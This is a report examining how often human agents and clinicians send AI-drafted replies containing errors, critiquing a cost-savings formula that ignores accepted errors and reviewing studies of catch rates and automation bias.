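# The Cost of Wrong AI Suggestions That Human Agents Accept

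## What did the cost model count, and what did it leave out?

Agent assistance is software that drafts replies for human customer-service workers, who are called agents. During a chat, the software uses the conversation so far to suggest a reply to the customer's latest message. The agent can send the suggestion as it is, edit it first, or ignore it and write something else. Some clinics use similar software for messages from patients.

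In 2023, researchers at LivePerson, a company that sells agent assistance, published a formula for the money this assistance saves. They said they had left out the cost of accepted errors, which are factually wrong or inappropriate suggestions that agents send to customers without correcting the fault, even if they edit other parts. A customer who acts on one may lose money, and the company may have to pay for a second conversation or a refund.

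### What the agent sees, and why companies pay for it

In Conversation Assist, LivePerson's own product, a recommended answer appears inside the chat. Agents can rate it with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. One button copies the answer into the agent's typing area, where the agent can change it. A side panel for looking up answers has another button that sends the answer immediately. Sending an answer therefore takes a click or two, while checking whether it is true may take a search through the customer's account or the company's policies.

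If a company has switched the feature on, a language model writes the reply. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and writes new text piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time. Because a likely continuation can be false, the reply may contain a factual error, such as a wrong refund period, a dead link, or a statement that a parcel has shipped when it is still in the warehouse. A reply may instead be inappropriate, meaning that it contains nothing false but the agent still should not send it, such as a cheerful sales line to a customer who has just reported a theft.

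LivePerson tells clients in its documentation that invented content turns up "from time to time". The software looks for invented web addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, which have recognizable formats, then blanks them out and highlights the gap for the agent to fill. A refund period of 60 days where the policy allows 30 looks like any other phrase, so LivePerson relies on the agent to catch it. An on-screen note asks agents to check that the answer is accurate and appropriate, and the company advises clients to train their agents in why this matters. Requiring a person to approve the software's output before it takes effect is usually called having a human in the loop.

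Companies buy the software mainly because agents' time is expensive. *The future of service is the story of now* (Deloitte Digital, 2026), a survey of 720 service leaders at large companies, found that the average cost of a human-assisted contact rose from $6.70 in 2024 to $7.80 in 2026, and that the companies lost an average of 38% of their contact-center staff in 2025. A workforce that turns over this fast always includes many beginners, and a drafted reply is most useful to someone who does not yet know the answer. *How to discover the ROI of real-time agent assist AI tools* (Malik and Howell, 2023), written for LivePerson's prospective buyers, says that agents also handle several chats at once and search long help articles while customers wait. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 199 service leaders and found that their spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall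 budgets grew by 2%, with many of them shifting funds away from labor.

### From seconds to dollars

A buyer in early 2023 faced an awkward choice. Large commercial models wrote replies that agents liked better, but a suggestion from one of them cost about a thousand times as much as a suggestion from a small model that the company ran itself. Howell, Christian and colleagues (2023), in *The economic trade-offs of large language models*, proposed a way to compare the two. Their measure, Expected Net Cost Savings (ENCS), is the money that a company saves per message:

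ENCS = S_U × P(U) + S_E × P(E) + S_I × P(I) − C

The agent may use the suggestion unchanged (U), edit it (E) or ignore it (I). Each P is the probability of that choice and each S is the money that it saves, while C is the cost of generating one suggestion. A second equation gives the savings:

S_x = R × (T_r − T_x)

Here R is the agent's hourly pay, T_r is the average time a reply takes without the software, and T_x is the time it takes with the software when the agent chooses action x. S_I is usually negative, because an agent who reads a suggestion and discards it has lost the time spent reading it. The whole formula is thus the time saved multiplied by the agent's pay, minus the price of the model.

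A saved second is worth a second's pay only if the agent has other work to do or the company can employ fewer agents. Howell and colleagues assume that agents always have more conversations or other work waiting. Their formula also leaves out development cost, which they account for afterwards by dividing it by the difference between ENCS and upkeep per message. The result is the number of suggestions needed to recover that cost. A company with heavy traffic reaches this number quickly. In one example from their appendix, a model that costs $50,100 to build pays for itself after about 905,000 messages, roughly a week's work for 500 agents.

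The case study was an unnamed retailer that sells goods on consignment and has about 350 agents, who sent about 1.2 million messages a year. The researchers picked 287 past conversations and had three models draft the next reply in each. One was a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that they had trained further on the retailer's chats and then compressed. The other two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and one from Cohere, which they guided only with written instructions. The researchers mixed the drafts with the replies that human agents had actually sent. Nine of the retailer's agents took part in the review, with five agents marking whether they would use, edit or ignore each draft.

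| Who or what wrote the reply | Used | Edited | Ignored | Cost per suggestion | Saving per message | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent | 77% | 12% | 10% | – | – | – |
| GPT-2, retrained and compressed | 57% | 16% | 28% | 0.0011¢ | 4.47¢ | $53,653 |
| Cohere, instructions only | 58% | 20% | 22% | 0.25¢ | 4.58¢ | $55,000 |
| GPT-3, instructions only | 69% | 14% | 17% | 1.09¢ | 4.24¢ | $50,920 |

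Howell and colleagues assume that an agent earns $10 an hour and needs 30 seconds to write a reply unaided. A suggestion sent unchanged saves 25 of those seconds, an edited one saves 20, and an ignored one wastes 5. Weighting these figures by the shares in the GPT-3 row of the table gives an average saving of 17.25 + 2.8 − 0.85 = 19.2 seconds per message. At $10 an hour, or 0.278 cents a second, that time is worth 5.33 cents. The suggestion costs 1.09 cents, which leaves a net saving of 4.24 cents per message, or about $51,000 a year for 1.2 million messages.

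The models and their prices are now out of date, and the $10 hourly wage looks low by American standards. The median wage for US customer-service representatives was $21.53 an hour in May 2025, and $17.96 in retail, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. At the retail wage, the same 19.2 seconds would leave a saving of about 8.5 cents a message. The $10 figure is less surprising for a company whose agents work in countries with lower wages.

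The paper's best configurations save about $60,000 a year, which Howell and colleagues describe as 60% of the retailer's agent budget. The 60% must refer only to the time that agents spend composing messages. At 30 seconds each, 1.2 million messages take 10,000 hours, which cost $100,000 at $10 an hour. Spread over 350 agents, that is under 29 hours a year each, so the agents' full payroll would surely be far larger.

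The best configurations were also not among the three that agents judged. Howell and colleagues estimated the use, edit and ignore shares for eight other setups from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a reply's wording is under the model. For a reply of N words to which the model assigns probability P, perplexity is the Nth root of 1/P. Agents tended to use replies with low perplexity, so the researchers fitted a straight line to predict the shares from it. Most of the GPT-2 variants had an estimated saving of just under 5 cents a message. A version of GPT-3 with extra training had an estimated loss of 1.56 cents a message, or $18,691 a year, because each of its suggestions cost 6.54 cents.

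ENCS can turn negative, and it showed that one model was too expensive to run. It also falls when agents ignore a model's suggestions, but false suggestions don't lower it if agents send them.

### The missing term

Howell and colleagues leave out the cost of an agent sending an inappropriate or incorrect reply, and they say so in a short list of simplifying assumptions. They assume instead that "agents read all suggestions carefully", and they call the risk and cost of such errors "a critical area for further study".

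In the refund example, a customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the AI suggests 60 days when the policy is 30. By the paper's numbers, an agent who sends the reply unchanged saves the company 6.94 cents. An agent who notices the mistake and corrects the figure saves 5.56 cents, and one who discards the suggestion and types the right answer costs the company 1.39 cents. Catching the error therefore lowers the calculated savings by up to 8.3 cents. The calculation leaves out whatever happens when the customer tries to return the coat on day 45. As a result, a model whose errors are hard to spot would show higher savings than an otherwise similar model whose errors are obvious.

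An agent can read a suggestion carefully and still send an error, because the text alone may not show whether it is true. For example, an agent can't tell from the words "your order shipped yesterday" whether the order shipped. The timings also leave little room for checking. An accepted suggestion saves 25 seconds out of 30, which leaves 5 seconds to read it, decide and click. The appendix example allows only 4 seconds, with messages that average 150 characters. That may be enough time to read two sentences, but not to open the customer's account.

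The case study could not show how often agents would have accepted an error, because of how it was built. The models had no connection to the retailer's records, so the researchers chose test conversations in which the right reply did not always depend on a database lookup. That was sensible for comparing writing quality, but it left fewer messages about particular orders, payments and dates, where a model without access to the records has the most opportunity to make things up.

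The nine agents worked in an annotation tool, on chats with random stand-ins for the real names and numbers. They were told to choose "edit" if a fact would need verifying and changing, but also to "feel free to go with your gut". This is a fair way to learn what agents like, but agents who judge by instinct and can't look up the real order have no way to find a false delivery date.

A separate team labeled the same suggestions for other qualities, but not for correctness. These annotators had no access to the retailer's knowledge base. They recorded whether a suggestion contained a checkable statement and treated every such statement as true. They marked nearly all the suggestions "safe", but safety covered things like obscenity, health claims and leaked personal information, so a reply with a wrong return deadline would still have counted as safe. Agents' willingness to use a reply correlated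 most strongly with whether it made sense (0.44) and whether it sounded like something an agent would write (0.37). How it would have correlated with correctness is unknown.

The "use" figure is not a measure of accuracy, and 69% used does not mean roughly 69% right, because much of the choice between using and ignoring a reply was taste. Real agents had sent every human reply in the table to real customers, yet the judges would have ignored 10% of them and edited another 12%. The judges also agreed little with one another, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

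The same thing happens in live use. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at T-Tech that proposes chat messages and on-screen actions to agents. Over a week, agents accepted 50.81% of the proposed messages. The researchers also analyzed 9,370 rejected proposals of all kinds and attributed 37.2% of the rejections to agents' preferences or optional steps. If agents reject so many proposals that have nothing wrong with them, a rejection is weak evidence of an error. Acceptance may be equally weak evidence that a proposal was correct, though the T-Tech figures do not measure that directly.

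Working conditions probably lead agents to accept suggestions more often than the nine judges did in the experiment. The judges earned a flat rate per judgment, with no bonus or penalty attached to what they chose. Many agents work to targets for how long a conversation may take, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that they may be under pressure to answer a set number of calls. Howell and colleagues also say that such targets could raise the acceptance rate. ENCS counts a higher acceptance rate as a larger saving, whether agents have come to trust good suggestions or have stopped checking them.

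Citing earlier research on vigilance, they also expect agents' attention to wane as the model gets better, which would reduce the benefit of having a human in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that agents read carefully. If the expectation is right, the share of errors an agent catches is not fixed, and it may fall just as the savings rise.

None of this proves that the retailer would have lost money. Agents make mistakes without any software, and Howell and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model may write better replies than an inexperienced or badly distracted agent. If so, the missing term could be a gain. They also leave out any benefit from happier customers. But the savings are small enough for the missing term to matter, whether it is a loss or a gain. The three models that agents judged differ by at most $4,080 a year, or about a third of a cent per message.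 A few extra expensive mistakes from one model would change which one a buyer should choose.

To their credit, Howell and colleagues put all this in the paper. But in LivePerson's blog post about the formula, Malik and Howell write that agents review and approve each reply, "ensuring accuracy and relevance in every interaction". They acknowledge only in a footnote further down, accurately, that ENCS does not consider the cost of an agent using an incorrect response. A buyer who believes that agents' review ensures accuracy has no reason to worry about that missing cost.

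Later business cases have a similar omission. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Google Cloud Customer Engagement Suite* (2025), a study commissioned by Google Cloud, multiplies 120 seconds saved per contact by 14.4 million contacts and a labor cost of $9.00 an hour, which gives $4.32 million in the first year. The costs it counts are Google's fees, setup, upkeep and training. Forrester reduces the time savings by 10% for risk, but the risks it lists are factors such as a company's existing tools and labor costs, and no line covers wrong answers. Most of the time saved comes from identity checks, searches and call summaries, so the study provides little information about drafted replies in particular.

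*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more careful cost model for a different kind of work. It estimates what language models are worth to security operations centers, where analysts sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks. The cost model includes the time analysts spend checking the language model's output and redoing tasks it got wrong. With those costs included, most of the simulated configurations lose money. But the cost model holds the quality of the finished work at the level humans reach alone, so it assumes that analysts catch every wrong output.

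## How often are suggestions wrong, and how often are the wrong ones sent?

ENCS rests on the assumption that agents read every suggestion carefully, and the cost model for security operations centers goes further and assumes that people catch every wrong output. How far either assumption is from the truth depends on two numbers. The wrong-suggestion rate is the share of suggestions that contain an error before anyone reviews them. The catch rate is the share of those wrong suggestions that the reviewer corrects or rejects. Together they give the share of all suggestions that become accepted errors:

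accepted errors = wrong-suggestion rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 8% of suggestions are wrong and agents catch three quarters of them, 2% of all suggestions reach customers uncorrected. The share is also 2% if 4% are wrong and agents catch half. A company that counts only the errors its customers receive therefore can't tell whether its model or its review is weaker.

This definition also counts a wrong suggestion as caught when an agent rejects it because she dislikes its wording, even if she never notices the error.

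### Five kinds of error

Agents need different knowledge to notice different errors. In the examples below, a customer wants to return a coat.

| Kind of error | Suggestion | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "Your refund went out on Monday." | The refund is still waiting for approval. |
| Outdated rule | "You have 60 days to return it." | The company cut the period to 30 days last month. |
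| Right rule, wrong case | "You have 30 days to return it." | That is the rule for ordinary purchases, and she bought the coat in a final sale. |
| Omission | "Post it back to us and we'll refund you." | The company refuses coats without their tags, and she has just mentioned cutting hers off. |
| Unsuitable tone or disclosure | "Good news! Your husband bought the same coat on Friday." | The purchase was his business, and possibly a present. |

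An agent who knows the current policy by heart will spot the 60 days at once. She has to open the customer's account to spot the false refund date, and the order to spot the final sale.

Real systems make these errors too. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about T-Tech's referral program, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. Quality assessors who read 674 of its answers found that it sometimes confused the inviter with the invited friend, applying the right rule to the wrong case. It also left out when a bonus would arrive and ignored customers' frustration. T-Tech also has a rule against telling the invited friend what the inviter will earn.

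Both agents and error measurements can miss outdated rules. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of software that answers questions about products, includes a guide for human raters that defines a hallucination as information not in the manual. An answer copied accurately from an outdated manual therefore doesn't count as a hallucination. The guide has a separate label, "partial answer", for replies that leave out something important.

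Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the agent has to think of something that isn't on the screen. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations, gives the same explanation for why clinicians may struggle to find what a draft has left out.

Dictated medical notes, an older kind of machine draft, offer some indirect evidence. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, tracked errors in 217 notes that were drafted by speech-recognition software, corrected by a professional transcriptionist and then signed by the physician. Wrongly inserted words made up 27.0% of the errors in the software's drafts and 24.7% of those left in the signed notes, while the share of missing words rose from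 34.7% to 40.5%. Most of the errors involved ordinary English words and did little damage. But in one note, the physician had dictated oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, the software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

If agents miss omissions more often than false facts, omissions will make up a larger share of the errors that customers receive than of the errors in the suggestions. Suppose that 100 wrong suggestions consist of 60 false facts and 40 omissions, and that agents catch 80% of the false facts but only 25% of the omissions. They then send 12 false facts and 30 omissions. A company that tested its model only for false facts would overlook 30 of the 42 errors that reached customers.

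### How often the drafts are wrong

None of the studies discussed here measured how often the drafts shown to customer-service agents are wrong. This is a serious gap, because any estimate of the cost of accepted errors depends on that rate. The closest measurement, from T-Tech, is for a chatbot whose answers go straight to customers.

Assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the new system's conversations that they reviewed, compared with 25.9% for the scripted bot it replaced. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, they found a critical error in 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%).

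Agent assistance in general could easily do worse than this chatbot. The chatbot covers a single program, and T-Tech's staff had rewritten the documentation for it after checking 8,680 factual claims from past replies. It also closes about 81% of conversations by itself and leaves the rest to people. Agent assistance drafts replies for conversations that have already reached a person, and these may be harder. However, the chatbot's rates are per conversation, and a conversation usually contains several messages, so the rate per message would be lower.

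Stoianov and colleagues also tested several models on material closer to an agent's normal work. The models answered the customer's latest message in 500 past conversations that the scripted bot had failed to finish and a human agent had handled. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, flagged 8.6% of the final chatbot's written answers for unsupported claims, distorted evidence or broken response rules. It flagged 17.5% of its own answers, written with the same tools, and 68.6% of those from the open model that T-Tech started from, before any training. The rate of wrong suggestions therefore depends on the model and its training, so a company can't assume that a competitor's rate applies to its own system.

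A flagged answer is not always false, because an unsupported claim may be true. By a similar standard, a quarter of the factual claims in the human agents' own replies lacked full support, often because the agents could see customer records that the software could not. The rate of flagged answers is also not enough to judge a model by. The final chatbot had the lowest rate but also the lowest score for addressing what the customer needed, at 71.5%, while the untrained model had the highest rate and scored 89.0%.

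Medical messaging has more measurements, but the largest recent study measured how much clinicians would have to edit drafts, not how often the drafts were wrong. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from a hospital system's online portal. They trained models on about 144,000 of these pairs and tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message to identify what the clinician would have to delete and add.

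The score combines precision (P), the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall (R), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. It is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either share is low. The best commercial setup, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a list of themes that a good reply might cover, averaged 20% for precision, 43% for recall and 26% for the combined score. A clinician would have deleted about four fifths of a typical draft.

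Seegmiller and colleagues also tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, and the combined score was 24%. Two competent people evidently write quite different messages to the same patient, so most of what a clinician would change need not be wrong, and the earlier result should not be read as an error rate of 80%. The study did not count factual errors, although Dartmouth's summary of it is titled *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. It also did not observe clinicians editing these drafts for real patients, because the hospital system does not allow the researchers' models to be used that way.

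The study is more informative about omissions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and about medication in 5%. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medication might require some change in diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked the draft for factual errors could miss that omission.

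An older, often-cited figure does concern harm. Researchers at Mass General Brigham had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, invent 100 cancer patients with a question each and draft the replies, which six radiation oncologists judged. Medical Xpress' *Research identifies pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited and 0.6% could have risked death. The usual reason was again an omission, with the draft failing to tell the patient to get medical care immediately. The model is long out of date, so the 7.1% is a poor guide to current ones.

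In the same study, the error rate depends heavily on the definition of "wrong". The oncologists considered 82.1% of the drafts safe and 58.3% fit to send without editing, so one could accurately put the share of faulty drafts at 7%, 18% or 42%. A customer-service company faces the same choice when it decides whether a reply that is true but curt counts as an error.

The error rate also depends on how difficult the questions are. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI replies to patients. In one, GPT-4 answered all of the simple administrative questions appropriately and completely, but only 75% of the complex ones. A company that uses agent assistance mostly for questions about opening hours will see fewer errors than one that uses the same model for disputed charges.

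Sampling can also distort error rates. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in drafts from Stanford's clinics into 59 types. A physician then reviewed 100 drafts, half of them deliberately chosen because an automatic checker had flagged them, and found errors in 57, including 54 with faults of clinical reasoning. The checker flagged only about a fifth of the larger collection the sample came from, so 57% can't be taken as the general error rate.

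Some researchers count errors by sentence instead of by message. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted medical notes contained hallucinations, and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences spoken in the consultation. If every sentence had a 1.47% chance of being invented, about 4.3% of three-sentence customer replies would contain an invention, compared with about 45% of 40-sentence notes. This advantage of short replies may not extend to omissions.

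### How often reviewers let errors through

The most direct test of reviewers is a 2025 simulation by researchers at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. The figures here come from a news report, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients. Four drafts had serious faults. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

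At least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four faults, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so at least a fifth of the physicians edited a faulty draft and left the fault in place. An edit doesn't show that the reviewer checked the facts, so a company that treats edited suggestions as safe will undercount its accepted errors.

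The experiment was small, so if 13 of 20 physicians missed an error, the true share who would miss it could plausibly be from 41% to 85%. Faulty drafts made up 22% of the total, which may be far from the share in a real clinic, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Even so, the participants were practicing physicians who had been asked to review the drafts. Afterwards, 90% of them said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

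A mammography experiment found similar catch rates in a very different task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard breast-imaging scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. This tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it is called automation bias.

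Those numbers may not apply to hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a 30% error rate is much higher than that of the systems hospitals use. People who follow wrong suggestions may still do better with the software than without it. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also describes, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without.

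The experiments also support the concern about omissions. In the primary care simulation, only five of the 20 physicians flagged the draft that overlooked the child's ketoacidosis. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI failed to mark when they worked alone, but 39% when they worked with the AI. In both cases the reviewers had the evidence in front of them, but many seem to have missed the problem because the software didn't point it out.

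Training people about AI did not remove the problem in the one relevant trial. Sánchez reports that 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour AI course reasoned less accurately when the suggestions available to them contained planted errors in three of six cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a milder effect. They gave online workers 122 difficult questions on which a model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. The workers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This help raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, roughly what the model scored alone. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, the latter too small to distinguish from chance. So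 wrong suggestions did not measurably reduce the workers' accuracy, whereas false ratings had apparently reduced the radiologists'. But the workers didn't become much better at finding the model's mistakes either. They also weren't experts, and answering quiz questions differs from approving messages.

### Where reviewers did better

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases. An audit found one fabricated entry in the drafts, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The resulting catch rate of 83% rests on that single error. The drafts also had six omissions, most of which seem to have been minor, since the physicians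 had left out the same items in 21 of the 36 corresponding notes they wrote themselves.

Reviewers can add errors to a draft as well as fix them. The simple formula ignores these added errors, but a full count would have to include them. In the study, independent physicians rated the notes for correctness on a five-point scale. Unedited drafts averaged 4.45, edited notes 4.38 and handwritten notes 4.20. The raters agreed poorly with each other on this measure, so the gap between unedited drafts and edited notes may not mean much.

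*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with complex heart conditions. For each patient, one cardiologist had help from an AI system and another did not. The cardiologists with AI did better, but they reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. The paper concludes that such hallucinations are "most often identified" when a cardiologist oversees the system.

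The cardiologists' own reports can't establish what share of the hallucinations they caught, because any they missed would not appear there. Someone else would have to find all the hallucinations first. The finished assessments provide stronger evidence, because specialists judged them without knowing who had used AI. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AI and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. The cardiologists who used AI apparently avoided enough mistakes of their own to make up for any hallucinations they missed.

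The most impressive reduction in errors comes from the study of dictated notes. Of the 217 notes, 63.6% had at least one clinically significant error after speech recognition, and 7.8% still had one when the physician signed them. O'Kane and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that human review meaningfully improves AI-drafted notes.

Professional transcriptionists first reduced the number of notes with a significant error from 138 to 32, or by 77%. Physicians then reduced it from 32 to 17, or by 47%. The physicians' figure is more relevant here, because a physician reading an edited note before signing it is more like an agent reviewing a suggestion than a transcriptionist is. The physicians had the advantage of reading their own words, but the transcriptionists had already corrected the easy errors.

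| Study | Reviewers | Share of drafts with an error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Economics | 20 primary care physicians | 22% | At most 35% for each error |
| Sánchez, mammography experiment | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20%, 25% and 46%, by rising experience |
| Zhou and colleagues, second review | Physicians signing their own notes | 15% | 47% of faulty notes cleared |
| Zhou and colleagues, first review | Professional transcriptionists | 64% | 77% of faulty notes cleared |
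| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians | 2% (inventions only) | 83% of one invention |

The radiologists' figures are the shares of wrongly labeled mammograms that they still rated correctly. Both columns for the dictated notes include only clinically significant errors.

### What separates high catch rates from low ones

The reviewers who did best often had their own idea of the right answer before they read the draft. The emergency physicians had written up the same 50 cases by hand, then taken an hour's break before they saw the AI's versions. An invented splint would stand out to someone who had just described the patient without one. The primary care physicians were reading about fictional patients they had never treated. The 83% from Seoul is therefore a poor forecast for ordinary use, where the draft is meant to save the physician from writing the note first.

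An agent's ability to spot a wrong suggestion varies with the question during a normal day. If she answers the question about return periods forty times a week, she will notice a wrong number. But she has no expectation about whether a particular parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday, so a wrong suggestion about that is harder to notice.

A reviewer who doesn't know the answer can still look it up if the source is close at hand. Medical transcriptionists normally work with the recording, and the cardiologists had the original scans and test results. The cardiologists could also question the AI system, which often withdrew something it had made up when challenged. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped people most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to a specific claim to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people tended to use the suggestion to avoid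 checking. An agent may be able to check a suggestion with one glance at an order screen, or may need to spend several minutes in another department's records.

Experience helped in most of the studies that recorded it. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still missed over half. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with these false markings as unremarkable when the markings were hidden, but only 23.3% when they were shown. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. This is a concern for contact centers because so many of their agents are beginners.

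The kind of error probably matters as much as the reviewer. Five of six physicians removed a procedure that had never happened, but only five of 20 noticed that a draft had overlooked a dangerous diagnosis. Whether finding errors is the reviewer's main job also matters. Transcriptionists are paid to correct text, while agents are paid to help customers and have the next chat waiting.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one condition. The studies differ in the reviewers, the errors, the time allowed and the stakes, often all at once, and no experiment here changed one of these while holding the rest fixed. Catch rates also don't consistently rise or fall with the share of faulty drafts, since they were highest where errors were most common and where they were rarest.

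Nearly all of the reviewers were also doctors. They have much more training than most agents and can lose their license over a bad mistake, which should make them more careful. But a refund rule is simpler than a diagnosis, and there is usually a page that settles the question. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so an agent's catch rate could be higher or lower than the medical figures.

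The number of wrong suggestions that reach customers depends heavily on how well agents catch them. Assessors found an error in 93 of every 1,000 conversations with T-Tech's chatbot. Suppose that T-Tech had instead shown the chatbot's answers to agents as suggestions. If agents caught 35% of the errors, the best that the primary care physicians managed on any one fault, about 60 conversations would still contain an error. If agents did as well as the emergency physicians, about 16 would. Better review alone would therefore reduce the number nearly fourfold, whereas replacing GPT-5.5 with T-Tech's specially trained model only halved the rate of flagged answers.

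## Why do people miss errors in text they have read, and does a better model help?

The comparison between better review and a better model treated the catch rate as fixed. Howell and colleagues expect agents to pay less attention as the model improves. If they do, a more accurate model will prevent fewer errors than its accuracy alone would suggest. How much of the benefit remains depends on why people miss errors.

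Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people miss errors, including automation bias and fading attention. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, radiology and searches through images, and only some from people reading AI-written text. Alternatively, an agent may check little because they have correctly judged that more checking would not be worth the time.

### Following the software

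Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't point it out. An agent who sends a false refund date that the software suggested makes an error of commission.

A strict measure of automation bias counts only the cases in which people answer correctly on their own, then switch to a wrong answer after seeing the software's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The rate of such reversals was about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung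 Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which 120 of the 5,264 AI predictions that pathologists saw were wrong. Twelve cases, or one for every ten wrong predictions, counted as harm from adopting the AI's error.

These rates are lower than those in the primary care simulation, in which at least 65% of physicians missed each planted fault. They are lower partly because a reversal rate leaves out everyone who would have been wrong anyway. The experts who estimated tumor cells had also worked out their own answers beforehand.

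Both of those studies used images and numbers, but automation bias has also been found with AI-written text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, which Chanda and colleagues describe as discriminating reliance rather than blind deference. An agent often has no answer of her own to keep, because she sees the suggestion before she starts to think.

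The trial of 44 physicians with AI training also used written advice, which came from ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of participants did. The average drop in scores therefore probably understates the effect on those who read the faulty advice.

### Confident wording and cited sources

Language models state false things as fluently as true ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that users mistake this fluency for reliability. A colleague's hesitant or clumsy wording can hint that they aren't sure, but an AI suggestion rarely contains such a hint. The argument is plausible, but in a review of the research, Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording makes automation bias worse.

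The closest evidence is about citations, which also make an answer look trustworthy. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the sources supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they agreed with it. When the model was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions (92%) where they judged that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where they judged that at least one did.

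The numbers are small, and the convincing sources were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers that had them may have been harder to spot for other reasons. Still, agent assistance can easily pair a wrong answer with a convincing source. If an outdated help page gives the return period as 60 days, a suggestion that links to it will look well supported, and an agent who follows the link will find the same figure.

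### Starting from a draft

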